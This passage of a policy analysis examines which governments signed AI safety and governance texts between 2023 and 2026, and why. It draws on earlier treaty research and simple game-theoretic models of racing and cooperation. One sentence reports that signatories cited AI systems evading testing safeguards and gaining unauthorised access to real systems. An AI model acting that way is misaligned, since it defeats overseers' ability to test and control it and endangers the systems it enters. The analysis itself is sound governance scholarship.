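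Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied a related group of treaties, which ban nuclear weapons from whole regions such as Latin America and Africa. They used event history analysis, which estimates what makes an event more or less likely over time, on all 109 states eligible to join. States involved in militarised conflict and states with nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. But states that expected conflict with the nuclear powers were more likely to ratify, perhaps because these treaties include a pledge for the nuclear powers to sign, promising not to use nuclear weapons against members. A threat can therefore make a state more or less willing to join, depending on whether the treaty reduces that threat. These results show that a state's security matters, but they are only indirect evidence of how it responds when a rival joins.

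### Which lessons apply to AI

The results of these studies are a better guide to what middle-sized hosts of data centres might do than to what the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, would do. Elkins and colleagues could detect fairly small effects because they had more than a thousand signatures. An AI agreement may depend mainly on the United States and China, and two decisions are too few for a statistical estimate. Most dates in a ratification record also belong to states that followed the leaders. Most of the largest economies had ratified the Montreal Protocol before it took effect, so later dates mostly show how other countries responded.

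*The NPT confronts emerging multipolarity* credits the NPT with much success during the Cold War, when there were two superpowers, and afterwards, when the United States was dominant. It warns that the treaty may do less well among several great powers. The record seems encouraging for an AI agreement led by two states, but that agreement would require the leading AI powers to restrain themselves. The NPT let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons in return for a general promise to negotiate disarmament, so their main task was to persuade other states not to acquire any.

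A rival's decision matters more when an agreement restricts technology with greater military value. A government that signs a bad investment treaty loses some control over taxes and regulation, while one that stops developing advanced AI as its rival secretly continues could lose a war. But the temptation to exploit a rival's restraint also grows with military value, so one state's joining could make its rival either more or less likely to join. Fuhrmann and Li's results suggest that the states with the most capability to give up would be the most reluctant to join. Most of the states eligible for the regional treaties they studied had no nuclear weapons programme, so the leading AI powers might be even more reluctant than the states in that study.

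Violations of investment treaties are easy to notice. When a government seizes an investor's property, the investor knows immediately and can begin arbitration without help from its home government. Elkins and colleagues cite a conservative count of 160 arbitration cases, and about 30 against Argentina alone. Nobody would automatically notice a secret training run, so a state deciding whether to join an AI agreement would have to think much harder about whether others would comply.

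States may join a treaty even if it allows inspections. Wasil and colleagues report that 193 states belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspectors into any member state, although most of these states had no chemical weapons to hide. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have exposed proprietary information, a concern that AI companies would share.

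Membership records can also fail to show a breakdown in verification. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both countries remained parties and said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as before.

AI also changes much faster than these treaties spread. Before the mid-1980s, governments rarely signed more than 20 investment treaties a year, but in the 1990s they averaged more than 100 a year. Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. In Gan's example of a monitored pause in AI development, by contrast, the two states stop supporting the pause after about 19 months.

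If membership of earlier treaties became more valuable over time, as Wagner's model assumes, slow growth did those treaties less harm, because a hesitant state would eventually have reason to join. Membership of an AI agreement might instead lose value as secret programmes became cheaper and harder to find. Suppose, in the complements version of the five-state example, the value of membership rises by 1 a year until year 4 and then falls at the same rate. A, B and C would still join, but D and E never would, and by year 5 C would want to leave.

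## Who has joined AI safety agreements since 2023

Since 2023, governments have signed at least seven international texts on AI safety or governance. Only the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is binding, and only on the states that ratify it. None of the seven limits how powerful a system anyone may train.

| Text | Who joined | Who stayed out | What they promised or supported |
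|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China and the UK | No leading AI power | To recognise the risks of frontier AI and cooperate on research |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and the UK | China, which attended | To work on identifying when AI risks become severe |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Signatories include the US, the UK, the EU, Canada and Japan | China, which took no part in the negotiations | To keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy |
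| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, India, France and Canada | US, UK | To promote open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and the UK | No leading AI power | To cooperate voluntarily on access to AI and on trustworthy systems |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 22 leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia | US, China, UK, France | Mandatory testing, common standards and a possible UN institution |
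| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, UK | US, China | Common evaluation methods, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers |

Reports differ on how many countries signed the Paris summit declaration in February 2025. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* gives 58, and Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* gives 61. The summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) counts participants from more than 100 countries, but these included companies, researchers and civil society groups as well as governments, so a country missing from the list of signatories had not necessarily refused to sign.

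China's absence from the Council of Europe convention does not mean it refused to join, because a state outside the Council that took no part in the negotiations can join only by invitation, after the convention takes effect. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council members, so a few small states could bring it into force without any country that has a leading AI developer. It also excludes national defence, which makes it easier for a military power to accept.

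### Who signed the Paris Call

Official lists of the governments that signed the November 2026 Paris Call differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, but notes that the list is not final and the text remains open to others. A version published the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Press reports also differ. BetaKit lists six countries, while Global News includes Japan.

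One official list names six governments and the other names nine. The Dutch version dates all nine signatures to 9 November, and the leaders of the three additional countries took part in that day's meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The three were probably missing from the shorter list because of slow paperwork, not because they followed the first six.

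France's choice of guests may explain most of the signatures. ABC Color, citing the French presidency, names eight countries whose leaders joined President Emmanuel Macron for the meeting, and all eight are on the Dutch list. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, but the United States did not sign. France presumably invited leaders it expected to agree, so the signatures are weak evidence of how any of them would have acted if the others had refused.

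Signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and to create a public repository for them. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers will disclose known risks and build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. All signatories commit to sharing information, reporting serious incidents and setting up early warning systems, though they have not yet decided whether this requires a new cooperation mechanism.

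Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signatories have no common limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word. The difference matters little in practice, because none of the three versions sets up a way for governments to check on one another.

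OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, although the US government did not. Google and Meta stayed out. The three signatories evidently did not think that an agreement with such light requirements would put them at a serious disadvantage. Their signatures do not indicate whether they would accept an agreement that stopped them from training larger models.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have dealt with each other mainly outside these agreements. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

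The White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording.

Before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him as wanting a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity".

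Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI and not to let AI take major military actions on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. It also reports Bessent's statement that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which means the understanding brought China no relief from the chip controls.

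Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding, at least in Bessent's account, extends that idea to other major military actions. It suggests that the two countries still agreed on some points after the American president changed.

An incident channel is much easier to agree on than a limit on development. Suppose each government loses 0.1 by staffing the channel and gains 2 if both use it. Joining then yields a net gain of 1.9 if the other government also joins and a loss of 0.1 if it doesn't. The decisions are strong complements, and neither side gives up any AI capability. If the channel works, it will show that Washington and Beijing can coordinate when they have little reason to cheat.

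Governments could find it harder to use the channel honestly than to open it. A government that reports a loss of control reveals a weakness in its systems to its rival, and perhaps what its laboratories were working on. If the disclosure harmed the sender more than the warning helped it, each side might want to receive reports without sending any. The undefined terms therefore matter, because how they are defined will determine how much each government has to reveal.

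### China's proposed organisation

In 2025 China also proposed a permanent international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Xi promoted at that year's APEC summit in South Korea. According to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, Xi said the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

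Xi has sought support from developing countries in particular. In July 2026, he offered to help them build their AI capabilities and urged them to use open-source AI. He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes these offers as an alternative to expensive Western systems.

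Such help could attract many members, since a country without a large AI industry would gain technology and give up very little. But anyone can download an open model, so a government would not have to join to get one. Training, computing time and infrastructure would be better rewards because China could reserve them for members. If a state joined for those benefits, its membership would show that it wanted cheaper AI, but not whether it would accept limits on dangerous systems.

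The September Call for Control, backed by 22 leaders, proposes that governments explore a different institution, under the United Nations. The institution could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds, according to the Hindustan Times (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea.

Governments that all want an international body can still face a coordination problem when two are proposed. Suppose membership is worth 5 to each of two states if they join the same body and 1 if they join different ones, and each gets an extra 1 from joining the body it helped to design. Each would rather join the other's body than be in a separate one, since 5 is more than 2. But each would rather the other made that concession, so both might wait. If both leading powers seemed willing to join one of the bodies, middle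 powers could reduce that risk by joining it.

### Statements that depend on a rival

Pakistan offered to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if India did. No government has made as explicit a conditional promise about these AI texts. The closest statements discuss which country is ahead in AI or express a general wish for reciprocity.

After the September summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and meant to stay ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more.

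Trump's refusal depends on China's position in the race, but not on whether China would restrain itself too. This fits the racing view, especially the version in which a government values being ahead for its own sake. If China caught up, he might still reject limits and race harder to regain the lead. Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model a leader can risk a pause that a country level with its rival cannot, because the leader still has a good chance of winning.

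Other American objections do not depend on China. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could hold AI back and said the United States wanted to keep its lead. At APEC in 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". If officials believe that regulation is harmful in itself, China's signature would not remove their objection. But these statements may be bargaining positions, since a government hoping for concessions has little reason to announce what it would accept.

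Bessent's talk of reciprocity leaves more room for a deal, but he named no step that the United States would take in return for a Chinese one. Testing the assurance view would require a more specific offer, such as a US promise to stop training runs above a certain size if China did the same and admitted inspectors. China's reply would show whether American restraint made Chinese restraint more likely.

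Some middle powers have deliberately kept their own approach. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the November Paris meeting that states could monitor models in different ways. Her government was still able to sign the Paris Call, and did, because it leaves safety standards to national authorities.

### Whether signatures and refusals spread

In February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris summit statement, the clearest apparent case of one refusal following another. The British government may have wanted to stay close to Washington, but it cited the national interest, and the two governments could also have had separate objections to the text. Canada signed, which BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* describes as a split from the American delegation. About 60 others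 also signed, so any influence the American refusal had was far from general.

The United Kingdom then signed the November 2026 Paris Call without the United States. This suggests that Britain does not simply follow Washington, although the two cases also differ in other ways. Britain had changed prime ministers, from Keir Starmer in 2025 to Andy Burnham by November 2026. The later text also focuses on safety, the subject of the Bletchley summit that Britain had hosted, while the earlier one covered sustainability and inclusion as well.

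A change of government is the simplest explanation for the United States' refusal to sign in Paris. The Biden administration joined the Bletchley and Seoul texts and signed the Council of Europe convention. The refusal came three weeks after Trump took office, and this explanation doesn't depend on anything China or any other state did in those weeks.

Comparing the American and Chinese signatures gives a rough test of whether each follows the other. Leaving out the convention, which China could not easily have joined, six texts remain:

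| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The two governments made the same choice on four of the six texts. If each had picked three of the six at random, they would have matched on at least four half the time. A pattern this weak is no evidence of mutual influence, but it is no evidence against it either, because six texts are too few and their commitments differ.

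The success of the September Call for Control, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched, may have encouraged the French government to seek its own agreement. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France did not sign the September call. Seven weeks after that call, France hosted the Paris Call, which cites the September text, and Finland and Norway signed it.

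But ABC Color describes the Paris meeting as a continuation of talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June, so France may have been planning something similar before September. The Paris signatories also aimed for less, promising common methods and more sharing of information, whereas the September signatories wanted mandatory testing and a possible UN institution. Most of the September group did not join the Paris one. Germany, Australia, Singapore, Spain and South Africa are missing from the Dutch list, perhaps because France did not invite them.

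The incidents of 2026 could explain why so many governments acted within a few months. The September signatories cited AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Burnham cited an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions when he called for international guardrails shortly before the December G20 summit in Miami. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the country's AI Security Institute had also told him that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement.

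### What the signatures reveal about the four views

Signing a voluntary declaration is weak evidence of what a state would give up. If a government gains more in goodwill than it loses by signing, it will sign whether or not its rivals do, even if it would refuse a real limit that all of them had accepted. Something close to this happened at the New Delhi summit, where Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected global governance of AI, but his government still endorsed the declaration.

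The long lists of signatories fit the free-riding view, which predicts broad membership when an agreement requires little. More than 80 countries joined in New Delhi, while only nine signed the somewhat more demanding Paris Call. However, the comparison is uneven because New Delhi hosted a large summit and Paris a small meeting, and the Paris list was only one day old.

If states free-ride, those able to attract laboratories from members should be the most tempted to stay out. France and Canada, which have ambitious AI companies in Mistral and Cohere, both signed, as did the two companies. This is little evidence against free riding, because the governments gave up little by signing. Each can still set its own standards, and Canada, which had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere according to Global News, did not have to compete any less.

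Middle powers also signed without waiting for the United States or China. They had no need to wait, because the text required little of them. If signing had meant a serious sacrifice, their decision would be hard to explain under the assurance view, because restraint by states with little compute achieves almost nothing while both leaders race. Middle powers may also hope to make later membership easier for others, as the United States did when it paid to develop unleaded engines. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute. In October 2026 it also agreed with Canada to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A state that joined later could use the same methods without developing them itself.

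The racing view better explains the behavior of the leaders, the United States and China. Neither has accepted a limit on frontier development, and neither joined the two multilateral texts of autumn 2026 that focused on controlling frontier AI. Their dialogue doesn't contradict this view, since rivals can race and still want to warn each other about accidents. But China's absence is weaker evidence for it than Trump's explicit refusal, because China may have stayed out because it prefers bodies it helped create.

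The texts don't test the club view, because none of them denies outsiders anything valuable. The Paris repository would be open to the public, so a state could read the evaluations without signing. Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, can offer chips but imposes no safety obligations.

The United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so either country could block the compact. The Paris Call, by contrast, could go ahead with the signatures of middle powers alone.
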